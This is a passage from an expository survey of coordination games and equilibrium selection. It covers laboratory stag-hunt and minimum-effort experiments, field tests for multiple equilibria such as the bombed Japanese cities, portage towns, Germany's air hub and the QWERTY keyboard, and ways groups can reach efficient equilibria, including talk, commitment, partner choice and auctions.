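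Later experimenters relaxed these conditions and usually got better results. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart gave groups more rounds and reduced the pay per round, so trying a higher effort cost less, and efficiency improved. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered more rounds and 101 effort levels instead of 7, and players experimented with small steps, mostly upward. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the reward at the best equilibrium, and players coordinated on it more. Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton found that 60% of players began with the risky action when they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when partners changed. Letting players talk also helps in many cases.

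Because most real groups have some of these advantages, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. Their claim about the laboratory is convincing, since the large groups reliably collapse in a demanding game and small changes to that game can prevent it. But laboratory evidence can't establish their claim about groups outside it. The share of experiments that end well depends on which games experimenters choose to run, and Devetag and Ortmann themselves say that a review like theirs can hardly settle how widespread failure is. They recommend choosing payoffs and group sizes to match real situations, which few of these experiments had done.

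### Who plays stag?

People facing the same payoffs and history still make different choices. Two recent experiments test whether a person who chooses stag in one game takes similar risks in others.

In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) compared people's choices in a stag hunt with their behaviour in indefinitely repeated games, where players don't know which round will be the last. Those who played stag were significantly more likely to cooperate in the repeated games. Earlier research had found few personal characteristics that reliably correlated with cooperation in such games.

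The connection makes sense because a repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a stag hunt, and cooperating in the first round carries the same kind of risk as hunting stag. Suppose the dilemma has payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and players have only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Two conditional cooperators expect 10 each in total, and two defectors expect 2 each. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects 7, and the cooperator expects 1. Mutual conditional cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who switches strategy alone loses 3 if the other is a conditional cooperator and 1 if the other is a defector, so the basin of attraction of cooperation is 3/4. If the chance of another round is only 25%, the basin shrinks to 1/4.

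Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, had 606 students at Purdue University play seven stag hunts, without learning the results, and then a more complicated team game. In the stag hunts, stag paid 70 if both players chose it and 10 to a player who chose it alone, while hare paid a fixed amount between 20 and 60. Gill and colleagues used the stag hunt choices to score each student's willingness to coordinate, giving a choice of stag more weight when its basin of attraction was larger.

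In the team game, each match paired two students for three rounds. In every round, each partner could first spend 15 points on an investment that raised the value of teamwork for the rest of the match. The increase ranged from 2 to 20 points, depending on the match. The pair then played a stag hunt. A student who worked alone got 73 points. Two who worked as a team each got the current value of teamwork, which started at 87, and a student who tried teamwork without the partner got 17. Before any investment, the basin of attraction of teamwork was only 0.2, as in the game of Cooper and his co-authors. Yet most pairs worked as a team. The partners stayed together, and each could see whether the other had invested. Gill and colleagues found that investing could signal an intention to choose teamwork.

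An increase of one standard deviation in a pair's average score from the stag hunts raised the chance of a fully efficient match by about seven percentage points, from a base of 43%. Skill at reading other people's emotions from photographs of their eyes also raised that chance, by about five points, while scores on a test of reasoning ability had only weak effects.

Even pairs that always worked as a team usually invested too little. An investment benefits both partners, but only one pays for it. In the last round, for example, an investment that costs 15 points and adds 10 for each partner leaves the pair 5 points better off but the investor 5 points worse off. Even partners who trust each other completely have this reason to hold back. Students invested more when the return was higher.

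## Is there evidence of multiple equilibria outside the laboratory?

In an experiment, economists know which equilibria exist because they chose the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, they see only what people do. Suppose one village hunts stag and the next hunts hare. The villages may be playing the same game but have settled in different equilibria. Or the second village may have so few stags that hunting hare is best whatever the others do, in which case the villages are playing different games. This is an identification problem, because the same observations fit both explanations. Measuring more features of the villages' forests helps, but an economist can't be sure of having measured everything that affects payoffs.

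### A temporary shock

One way to tell the explanations apart is to disturb the villages and see whether they return to their old habits. Suppose everyone hunts stag in the population of 21 hunters who each play against all the others, and an outsider forces some of them to hunt hare for a season. If he forces five, those five go back to stag when he leaves. If he forces nine, the others switch to hare too, and everyone keeps hunting hare after he leaves. But if stag were the best choice whatever the others did, everyone would return to it however many he had forced.

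A temporary shock with a permanent effect is therefore evidence of several equilibria, while recovery from a small shock is little evidence either way. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, conclude that a good test needs a large, clearly temporary shock, unrelated to how the places would otherwise have developed. They note that researchers rarely find one.

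### Japanese cities after the bombing

The Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War comes close to an experiment. It destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 targeted cities and killed 300,000 people, according to *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002). Some cities lost up to half their population as people died or fled, while about 80% of the roughly 300 cities in the sample escaped almost unharmed.

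Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth after the war with the part of its growth between 1940 and 1947 that the bombing explains. The slope would be 0 if the losses were permanent and −1 if cities recovered completely. The estimated slope for growth up to 1960 is −1.05. When prewar growth is controlled for, the estimate is −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city therefore regained its relative size within 15 to 20 years.

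Returning refugees could explain some of this recovery. But the atomic bombs immediately killed more than 20% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities also returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most.

Geography may determine how many people live in a city without determining what they make. In their later study, Davis and Weinstein therefore looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. The damage varied widely even between industries in the same city. In Nagoya, machinery output fell by more than 35% relative to the national industry between 1938 and 1948, while ceramics output rose by 21%.

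If an industry could settle at several levels in the same city, it would recover from a mild shock but stay smaller after a severe one. Davis and Weinstein fitted models with one, two, three and four equilibria and compared them using a measure that penalises extra parameters. The one-equilibrium model did best for total manufacturing and for individual industries. For population, the two-equilibrium model did slightly better, but it implied that harder-hit cities ended up larger, which contradicts the theory.

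Individual industries recovered less fully than whole cities. By 1969 the industries had regained about two thirds of what they lost, or three quarters excluding Hiroshima. The test also assumes that the same percentage loss would push any city or industry into a lower equilibrium, which need not be true.

Expectations pose a more basic difficulty. If everyone expected Hiroshima to recover, it made sense to rebuild there even if another site would have been just as good. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that they couldn't observe expectations. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, add that surviving roads and buildings may have served as focal points for reconstruction, and that property rights may have kept economic activity where it was.

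*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) strengthens this doubt with data on individual city blocks in Hiroshima from before and after the bomb. The destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and the natural and other fixed advantages that the researchers could measure don't explain this recovery. The Japanese studies show that even a severe temporary shock may not move a city to another equilibrium, but they don't rule out that another one existed.

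### Towns that outlived their purpose

Cities sometimes remain after their original natural advantages disappear. In colonial North America, rapids forced traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland, a practice called portage. Settlements grew up where they stopped. At the falls of the James River, boats from inland Virginia delivered tobacco to ocean-going ships that could go no further upstream, and the trading place became Richmond. Canals and railways made such stops unnecessary in the nineteenth century.

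Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied what happened to these places later. In the southeastern United States, the last rapids before the sea lie along a geological boundary called the fall line. They treated every point where a river crosses the fall line as a portage site, whether or not they knew of an early town there, to avoid picking only the towns that had survived. They compared these sites with other places in the same river basins.

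In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a portage site were about three times as densely populated as expected from their closeness to the river and the fall line alone. For counties, the ratio was about 2.5. Density was also higher where the river drained a larger area upstream, which would once have meant more trade. Augusta, at the falls of the Savannah River, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, at the falls of the much smaller Ogeechee. The Mississippi also crosses the fall line, but it has no rapids there, and no city grew up at the crossing.

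The portage towns did not decline relative to other places after losing their advantage. Bleakley and Lin think the most likely reason is that people and firms want to be near each other, and the old trading sites determined where they gathered. People might instead have stayed until the towns' existing buildings and infrastructure wore out, but in 1990 fewer than 15% of homes in portage counties were over 50 years old, compared with 20% in the other counties studied. Portage counties also had no more housing, roads or railways than other counties of the same density. Bleakley and Lin can't rule out that some other lasting asset kept people there.

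A theory with only one equilibrium predicts that the bombed Japanese cities would recover, because their natural advantages were still there, and that the portage towns would shrink, because theirs were gone. The Japanese cities did recover, but the portage towns did not shrink. A theory with several equilibria can account for both results if the bombing was not enough to push cities past a threshold, or if people expected them to recover. The American evidence is more informative because the two kinds of theory predict different outcomes for the portage towns. Bleakley and Lin also suggest that natural advantages vary more across Japan than across the flat American Midwest and coastal South, which would give history less influence over where Japanese cities are.

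### Germany's air hub

The division of Germany moved the country's main air hub from Berlin to Frankfurt. In 1937, Berlin handled 30.8% of German air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5%. In 1988, Frankfurt handled 36.5% of West German passengers and Berlin 8.4%. Germany reunified in 1990, which few people had expected. If Berlin's natural advantages determined the hub's location, the hub should then have started to move back, but Redding and colleagues (2011) found no sign of this in data up to 2002.

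They checked whether Frankfurt had acquired better fundamentals in the meantime. In each of 15 other European countries, the largest airport in 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it served the country's largest city, so a general change in the airline industry doesn't explain the move. German airports are also close enough together that differences in distance to foreign destinations explain little of Frankfurt's lead.

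Frankfurt does not have more local customers than Berlin either. Of its nearly 24 million departing passengers in 2002, about 4.6 million had come by ground transport from within 50 kilometres, compared with 5.1 million in Berlin. Almost half of Frankfurt's passengers were changing planes there because it was already the hub. Redding and colleagues estimate that moving the hub to another large German city would change profits by much less than the cost of building a new hub.

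This is good evidence that history determined the hub's location, but not necessarily that airlines failed to coordinate. In the model used by Redding and colleagues, a single airline chooses the hub and stays because it has already paid for it. Even with only one airline deciding, the model has several steady states, or places where the hub would stay once built. With several airlines, each would also benefit from the others' connecting flights, and the choice of hub would become a coordination game.

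### Did history choose a worse place?

The studies of portage towns and the German air hub show persistence, but they don't show that people would be better off elsewhere. Many sites along the same rivers might have done equally well. If profits would be similar in Berlin and Frankfurt, the airlines have little reason to care which city has the hub.

Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch found stronger evidence in *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018) that staying in an old equilibrium can be harmful. The Romans built towns in both Britain and France, often in places that suited their roads. After the Western Roman Empire collapsed, town life largely ended in Britain but continued in France. When towns revived in Britain, people were more likely than in France to choose new sites with access to navigable water, which had become important for trade. Many French towns stayed at their Roman sites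 without this access, which held back their growth.

Unlike the portage study, this comparison identifies a feature that made some surviving sites worse than the alternatives. But it does not fully measure welfare, because Britain's new sites came after a collapse that was very harmful. Britain and France also differed in many other ways.

### When radio stations play commercials

Even without a shock, differences between many separate groups playing the same game at the same time can reveal multiple equilibria. American music radio is one such case, because stations compete mainly within local markets. Many listeners change station when commercials start, so a station may want to play its commercials at the same time as its rivals do.

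*Coordination games, multiple equilibria and the timing of radio commercials*, an earlier version of Andrew Sweeting's study, uses data from 147 markets. During drivetime, when many people listen in their cars, commercials cluster at different times in different markets. If stations clustered only because a certain minute of the hour suited all of them, we would expect commercials to cluster at the same minute in every market.

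Differences between markets can also help measure how much stations care about coordinating. Suppose each station chooses between an early and a late slot, and write

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *p*,

where *p* is the share of stations choosing the early slot, *a* measures how attractive that slot is in itself, and *b* measures how much more attractive it becomes as others use it. This is the logit rule from the laboratory games. If 70% of stations choose the early slot in every market, the left side is always 0.85. The stations might simply like that slot, with *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0, or they might be following each other, with *a* = −2.1 and *b* = 4.2.

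Now suppose the share is 70% in some markets and 30% in others. The left side is 0.85 in the first group and −0.85 in the second, and only *a* = −2.1 and *b* = 4.2 fit both. Multiple equilibria usually make a game harder to predict, but here they make it possible to measure the incentive to coordinate. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in all markets. If the early slot suited stations in some cities better than in others, perhaps because of local habits, the same shares could arise without any incentive to coordinate.

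Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, concludes that stations want to play commercials at the same time but that their coordination is far from perfect. Better coordination would help stations and advertisers, but not listeners who want to avoid the commercials, so whether it would be more efficient depends on whose payoffs we count.

### Sweden changes sides

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is such a simple game that its equilibria are obvious. Everyone wants to drive on the same side as everyone else, and countries with similar cars and roads have settled on different sides. Sweden moved from one equilibrium to the other at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, when its drivers switched from left to right.

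Driving on the right seemed better for Sweden because its neighbours did so and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made it harder for drivers keeping left to see past the car ahead when overtaking. Yet in a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters voted to stay on the left. A driver who switched alone would have risked a crash, so the government had to change everyone's behaviour at once. It ran a long publicity campaign, rebuilt junctions, replaced signs and kept most private traffic off the roads for several hours around the switch.

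These changes to the roads and the law were permanent, so the switch is an imperfect example of a temporary shock. But the morning after, a driver had good reason to keep right even without police around, because everyone else was doing so.

Accident figures don't show that the new equilibrium was safer. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40% at first but returned to normal within about six weeks, and by 1969 accident rates were back to their earlier level. People probably drove more carefully while the change was new. The argument that the new equilibrium was more efficient therefore depends on easier travel across borders and a better match with the cars.

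### Are we stuck with a worse keyboard?

Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the standard English keyboard layout, QWERTY, became a worldwide convention through historical accidents. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession, and the layout came from attempts to prevent this. Once people learned to touch-type, offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices already had. QWERTY was already the standard by the time better machines solved the jamming problem.

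In David's account, typists and employers are in the worse equilibrium of the typewriter game, and both would prefer to match on the keyboard layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in the 1930s. The main evidence that this layout is better comes from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which suggested that typists who switched would make up the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

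Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had measured its Dvorak and QWERTY typists' progress differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak, and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, was probably involved in the tests. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY group improved more. Supporters of the Dvorak layout have accused Strong of bias, but Liebowitz and Margolis also cite later ergonomic research that found the layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

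They also question whether the market could have stayed stuck if the gains from switching had been large. QWERTY had competed with other layouts in the typewriter's early years, and a large employer could have bought Dvorak machines, retrained its typists and kept much of the benefit even if no one else switched.

Even a small advantage could matter over a career. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist recovers the lost time after about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work. Someone who has never learned to type would have no old habit to replace. But the evidence for even this advantage is mixed, and a year is far longer than the ten-day recovery time that made QWERTY look like a serious market failure.

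Bleakley and Lin compare the portage towns to David's example of the QWERTY keyboard, because in both cases an early choice may still determine where or how people coordinate, even though the original reason for it has disappeared. The comparison holds even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout. The French use AZERTY and the Germans use QWERTZ, although differences between the languages may explain some of this variation. David's case for persistence is therefore stronger than his case for a large loss. Hardly anyone switches to the Dvorak layout today, even though anyone can do so in their computer's settings without buying a new machine.

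## Can the players reach the efficient equilibrium without an authority?

Sweden's government could make every driver change sides on the same morning. Two hunters in the hare-hare equilibrium have no such authority, and neither gains by switching to stag alone. But they can talk, make binding commitments, choose whom they hunt with, or agree to switch together. Some of these methods change only what the players expect of each other, while others change the game itself.

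### Promises to hunt stag

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are not binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In 1988, Joseph Farrell gave a reason to believe such messages. Suppose a hunter promises to hunt stag and expects his partner to believe him. He then expects her to hunt stag, so he would get 90 by keeping his promise and 65 by breaking it, and he keeps it. Theorists call a message like this self-committing.

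Aumann's objection still applies. A hunter who has already decided to hunt hare gets 65 if his partner believes his promise to hunt stag, and 60 if his partner hunts hare too. The promise is not self-signalling, because he wants his partner to believe it even when it is false. In some of the sixteen stag hunts that students played at once, a lone hare hunter got 45 instead of 65. With that payoff, he would prefer his partner to hunt hare too and would have no reason to lie.

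A promise to hunt stag can still help if some hare hunters are honest. Suppose 47% of hunters intend to hunt stag, the share in the first round of that experiment, and all of them say so. A listener who hears this promise hunts stag if fewer than about 55% of the other hunters make it falsely. If more do, she puts the chance of stag below 8/13 and hunts hare.

In Farrell's account, the speaker hasn't yet decided what to do, while in Aumann's the speaker has already decided. Gary Charness published a test of this difference in 2000, using Aumann's example. Players got 9 each at the better equilibrium and 7 each at the safe one, and a mismatch gave 8 to the player who chose the safe action and 0 to the other. Players usually reached the better equilibrium when they sent a message before choosing an action, but did so much less often when they had to choose first and send the message afterwards.

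Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross also let players talk in their 1992 stag hunt, where a player who chose hare always got 800 and so gained nothing by lying. When one player in each pair could send a message, 53% of pairs reached stag-stag in the later rounds, and when both could, 91% did. Stag was risky, and a player who sent the only message got no reassurance from the other player. In the battle of the sexes, where two messages can contradict each other, the same economists had found that pairs coordinated 95% of the time with one-way messages and 55% with two-way messages.

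In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2015), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50%. Senders told the truth more often, and receivers trusted them more.

Talk can also help larger groups. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine reached the efficient equilibrium more easily when they could send messages before playing minimum-effort and median games. Players often did what they had announced, but they didn't all announce the highest effort. In the minimum-effort game, a player who plans a low effort gains nothing if the others choose a higher one, so he has no reason either to mislead them or to tell them the truth.

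It also matters whether everyone knows what the others have heard. *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (Chen and Chen, 2011) describes an experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher in which groups of eight received advice from earlier players, most of whom recommended the highest effort. Groups reached that effort when the advice was common knowledge, but mostly failed when each player read it privately and had to guess what the others had read.

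### Promises that bind

A hunter can make his promise to hunt stag credible by giving up the alternative. If he leaves his snares at home and his partner sees this, she knows he will hunt stag, and her best reply is to hunt stag too. Giving up an option therefore raises his payoff from 60 to 90. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2014) studies a game in which players can rule out some of their own actions over several rounds before choosing from the rest. It proves that in the stag hunt the equilibrium outcome is unique and efficient, even though the players make these commitments simultaneously.

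Players can also commit gradually. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players of the minimum-effort game post an effort and revise it when they get the chance. The efforts posted when time runs out are the ones that count. An early post is mostly communication, but a later one is closer to a commitment because the player may not get another chance to revise it.

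Suppose two hunters have both posted hare, and one of them gets what he thinks is his last chance to revise. If he switches to stag, his partner will follow if she gets another turn, because she then gets 90 instead of 65, and he gets 90 too. If she doesn't get another turn, he ends up with 20. Switching is therefore better for him than staying with hare, which gives him 60, if the probability that she gets another turn exceeds 4/7, about 57%.

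Avoyan and Ramos show that in theory their procedure leaves only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, players earned significantly more with it, and it led to more efficient outcomes than several forms of non-binding communication.

### Starting small

In the minimum-effort game, fixed pairs usually reach the highest effort, while large groups usually collapse to the lowest. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) therefore tried to build a large group from a successful pair. Each growth session had twelve students. Two played at first, and the others joined over 22 rounds, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. The cost of effort was again one half.

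With two effort levels, players in a new group of twelve need to be about 94% sure that each of the others will choose high effort before it is the better choice for them. If eleven players already trust each other to choose high effort and one joins, they need to be only 50% sure of the newcomer. But the newcomer must also trust them, and they must know that the newcomer does. In nine of the growth sessions, newcomers saw the lowest effort anyone had chosen in each earlier round, and everyone knew that they had seen it. In three others, newcomers waited in another room and didn't learn the history.

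The table shows the fourth round in which all twelve students played.

| How the group formed | Lowest effort in each session | Students choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Started with twelve | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew, newcomers didn't know it | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

All five groups that started with twelve players fell to a minimum effort of 1. The groups whose newcomers didn't know the history had reached 1 by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three kept a minimum of 7 until they reached twelve players and for at least two rounds afterwards, while three others were already at 1 when the twelfth player joined. With each session counted as one observation, the advantage of groups with informed newcomers over groups that started large is only weakly significant. Still, no earlier experiment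 with this game had produced an efficient group of this size, and the potential strongly favours the lowest effort.

Growth can also lead players to expect lower effort. In one session, the minimum fell by 1 when new players joined, and several students came to expect this and lowered their efforts in advance. In another experiment, Weber let a player acting as manager decide how fast the group grew. All four managers added people too quickly at first and saw the minimum drop. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of twelve at minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

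### Choosing partners

Players who can choose whom to interact with can avoid the least cooperative members of their group. In an experiment published in 2016 by Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel, people in groups of 8 and 24 had this choice while playing a minimum-effort game. Groups of both sizes reached the efficient equilibrium, and total payoffs were 40% to 60% higher than without the choice. In the early rounds, people who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, who then raised theirs.

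Partner choice brings optimists together. It also means that low effort is no longer the safe choice, because a player who chooses it risks losing partners and, with them, part of his income.

In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave their group, and groups could merge. Larger groups were more productive, which gave people a reason to join them. In most communities, large, efficient groups came to dominate. They grew from small groups whose members always chose the highest effort, even after the minimum occasionally dipped. People who had doubted them at first eventually chose the highest effort too.

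### Rival teams and shared identity

Competition between groups can make players lose more from low effort. Chen and Chen describe a 2002 experiment by Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel in which two teams of seven each played a minimum-effort game. The team with the higher minimum got the usual payoffs and the other team got nothing. If they tied, everyone got half the usual payoffs. The average effort was 5.3, compared with 3.6 without competition. Telling teams about each other's minimum had no effect on its own. When the winners got a bonus and the losers weren't punished, the average was 4.5.

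The payoffs explain much of this. If every player on both teams chooses an effort of 4, each gets 50 points. A player who drops to 3 makes the team lose and gets nothing, while one who rises to 5 loses only 5 points. Without competition, either change would reduce the player's payoff by 10 points. Competition therefore makes choosing too little effort much riskier than choosing too much, although everyone choosing the lowest effort is still an equilibrium.

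Chen and Chen suggest that competition also gives people a stronger sense of belonging to a team, and they studied this effect separately in pairs. In their model, a player gives weight α to the partner's payoff and 1 − α to his own. Both payoffs include the lower of the two efforts, so he still counts it in full, but he counts only a share 1 − α of his own effort cost. The potential becomes

min(*e*) − *c*(1 − α) × (sum of both efforts).

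The potential is highest at the highest effort if 2*c*(1 − α) is below 1. At a cost of 0.75, where the potential for selfish players is highest at the lowest effort, α must be above 1/3. This means a player must care more than half as much about the partner's payoff as about his own.

Students played 50 rounds of Goeree and Holt's high-cost game, choosing efforts from 110 to 170. Dividing them into groups by the colour of a card made no significant difference. But in other sessions, group members first spent ten minutes in an online chat, working out whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each of two pictures. When they played against changing partners from their own group, they chose efforts about 24 units higher than students who had solved the puzzle alone. In the last five rounds, they averaged 166 out of 170, compared with 133 for those who had worked alone. Students who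 had chatted with their own group but played against the other one did no better than those who had worked alone, so the chat by itself doesn't explain the result.

There are other reasons for caution. Each treatment had only three sessions. Students who played within their group met only five different partners, while those without groups met eleven, and meeting the same people more often might have raised the grouped students' efforts. The estimates of α also reflect more than group identity, since the estimate was 0.87 in one session where students belonged to no group but efforts were high. Laboratory findings from this period also don't always replicate. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 studies that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014, and found a significant effect in the same direction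 in 11.

### Paying for a seat

An auction can reveal what players expect before they play. In the nine-player median game, each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, $1.20 if everyone chooses 6, and less at lower efforts. If a seat in the game costs $1.25, anyone who buys one must expect the group to reach 7, because no other equilibrium would cover the price. A buyer who reasons this way about the others, which game theorists call forward induction, also has good reason to choose 7.

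Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play, with eighteen people bidding for nine seats in every round. The bidders pushed the price so high that they could recover it only in the efficient equilibrium, and the group then reached that equilibrium. Similar groups without an auction had settled on inefficient equilibria.

In *The Efficiency-Enhancing Effect of Auctioning the Right to Play*, Crawford and Broseta (1998) explain this result with a model in which players' doubts about each other interact with learning from past rounds. They argue that equilibrium refinements don't explain it. The most optimistic bidders win the seats, and each of them can infer from a high price that the others are optimistic too.

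However, the winners keep little of the gain. At a price of $1.25, each has five cents left after reaching the best equilibrium, whereas players with free seats earn $1.00 each if they all settle on 4. Total welfare is higher with the auction only if we count the seller's revenue.

### Moving together

If players can make and keep agreements, an equilibrium survives only if no group can make all its members better off by switching together. Such an equilibrium is called strong. In the stag hunt, only stag-stag is strong, because both hunters gain by leaving hare-hare together. In the minimum-effort game, only the highest common effort is strong. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players gain by moving together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but either can then gain by defecting alone.

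The strong price of anarchy compares the worst strong equilibrium with the best possible outcome. When *n* players split the price of each link in a network equally, the worst Nash equilibrium can cost *n* times the optimum. Amir Epstein, Michal Feldman and Yishay Mansour proved that a strong equilibrium costs at most *Hₙ* times the optimum, where *Hₙ* is the *n*th harmonic number. For ten players, the limit is 2.93 times the optimum instead of 10 times.

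The proof sets players aside one at a time, like the earlier proof for strong equilibria in games with non-negative payoffs. Let *s* be a strong equilibrium and *o* the cheapest network. When a player is set aside, that player's cost in *s* is at most what it would be in *o* if only the remaining players shared that network, because the players already set aside could only reduce the cost in *o*.

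On a link that *x* players use in *o*, these limits are the full price for one player, half for another, a third for another, and so on. They add up to Rosenthal's sum, so

*C*(*s*) ≤ Φ(*o*) ≤ H*ₙ* · *C*(*o*).

The potential method gave the same limit for the best ordinary equilibrium. If groups can coordinate their moves, that limit therefore applies to every equilibrium that remains.

Bachrach and colleagues extend this argument to other games where joining never hurts anyone else. They apply their bound of λ/(1 + μ) to a game in which friends divide their effort among joint projects and split the value of each project equally. Suppose four people stand in a line and each neighboring pair shares a project. The two end projects are always worth 1 each, and the middle project is worth 100 if both its members put all their effort into it, and nothing otherwise. If neither does, neither gains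 by switching alone, and total welfare stays at 2 instead of 102. In these project games, the potential is half of welfare, so λ and μ are both 1/2 and every strong equilibrium has at least a third of the highest possible welfare.

Because many games have no strong equilibrium, Bachrach and colleagues also study a process in which random groups keep revising their strategies to maximise their members' total payoff. Smaller groups are more likely to get a turn. With *n* players, long-run average welfare is at least the guaranteed share for strong equilibria divided by H*ₙ*.

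In the stag hunt, this process lets both hunters move together in a third of all rounds, so they take three rounds on average to get from hare-hare to stag-stag, where they stay. In a minimum-effort game with fifteen players at the lowest effort, only a joint move by all fifteen helps, and that takes about 50 rounds on average. But the process assumes that a chosen group will carry out its plan, whereas fifteen people who have only agreed to raise their efforts still have to trust each other to do so.

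### Watching each other prepare

Hunters can learn something about each other's plans without any promises, because hunting stag requires different equipment from hunting hare. In Kuhle's *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (September 2026), each hunter first prepares for one animal. Each then gets a glimpse of the other's equipment, and this glimpse is correct with a probability above one half. The hunt goes ahead only if both agree. If either calls it off, both prepare again, and the delay slightly reduces their eventual payoffs.

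Scouting alone doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because if everyone always prepares for hare, there are no stag hunters to wait for. Kuhle therefore assumes that each hunter prepares for stag by accident in a small share of rounds. Suppose that share is 5%, each round of delay reduces the payoff by 1%, and glimpses are perfectly accurate. A hunter who always prepares for stag and agrees to hunt only when he sees stag equipment waits 20 rounds on average. His expected payoff is 75.6 after discounting for delay, compared with about 60 from hunting hare right away. If glimpses are wrong 1% of the time, his expected payoff from waiting is still about 68.

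In most models of learning, mistakes lead these hunters to hare, because a lone stag hunter gets only 20. Here, a hunter who prepares for stag can refuse to hunt with someone who has prepared for hare. This veto protects him until his partner prepares for stag by mistake. Rare mistakes toward hare don't upset stag-stag. Even if the partner sometimes prepares for hare and goes ahead regardless, preparing for stag remains the best choice as long as this happens less than 25/70, or about 36%, of the time.

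Kuhle proves that as glimpses become more accurate and delays cheaper, every equilibrium leads to stag-stag with a probability approaching one. The result covers equilibria where hunters respond to the whole history of play, so they can't sustain hare by punishing someone who keeps calling off the hunt. Here, a hunter who prepares for stag by accident agrees only if he sees stag equipment. With mistakes still at 5%, the guaranteed probability depends heavily on the other two numbers:

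| Wrong glimpses | Cost of each delay | Guaranteed probability of stag-stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | none |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 99% |

The result also requires that the hunt go ahead only if both hunters agree. If either hunter can force it without losing any payoff, one who has prepared for hare will do so, leaving a partner who prepared for stag with 20. All three equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt are possible again, and hare remains an equilibrium for any mistake rate up to 8/13. If forcing the hunt lowers a hunter's payoff by more than 65, the most a hare hunter can earn, nobody who has prepared for hare will do it, and the result holds again. If it lowers the payoff only slightly, hare can still be an equilibrium.

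Other theorists have obtained the efficient outcome by having players take turns, so that one leads and the other follows. In Kuhle's model, neither can lead, because both can change their preparations after any round they call off. The result therefore requires mistakes to keep occurring independently in every round. Kuhle leaves open what happens if some hunters are persistently more inclined to hunt stag than others.

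### From pairs to large groups

The scouting model has only two hunters, and its argument would be much weaker for a larger group. If a hunt needed ten people, someone who prepared for stag alone would have to wait for the other nine to prepare for stag by mistake in the same round. If each made that mistake 5% of the time, this would happen about once in 500 billion rounds. The experiments with oaths and group identity also used pairs, as did the experiment in which two-way messages brought 91% of pairs to stag-stag.

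Partner choice has the best laboratory record in large groups, since it worked with 24 people. Gradual growth has worked with twelve, though not reliably. Messages and auctions have worked with nine. Competition raised effort in teams of seven, but not all of them reached the highest effort level. Partner choice and competition reduce the payoff from low effort. The other methods depend on what players know about each other, not only on how well informed each player is. In Weber's successful groups, newcomers knew the group's history, and existing members knew that they knew it.

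## What can a planner with limited power do?

Many planners can't order people to switch to a better equilibrium. They can only pay people, advise them, control a few of them or choose what information they get. How much a planner has to do depends on which equilibrium she expects the players to choose. If she expects them to find the best one, she only has to make the desired outcome an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, stag-stag is already an equilibrium, so she doesn't have to do anything. A planner who assumes adversarial selection expects the players to end up in whichever equilibrium is worst for her, so she has to ensure that hare-hare is no longer an equilibrium.

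### Paying for stag

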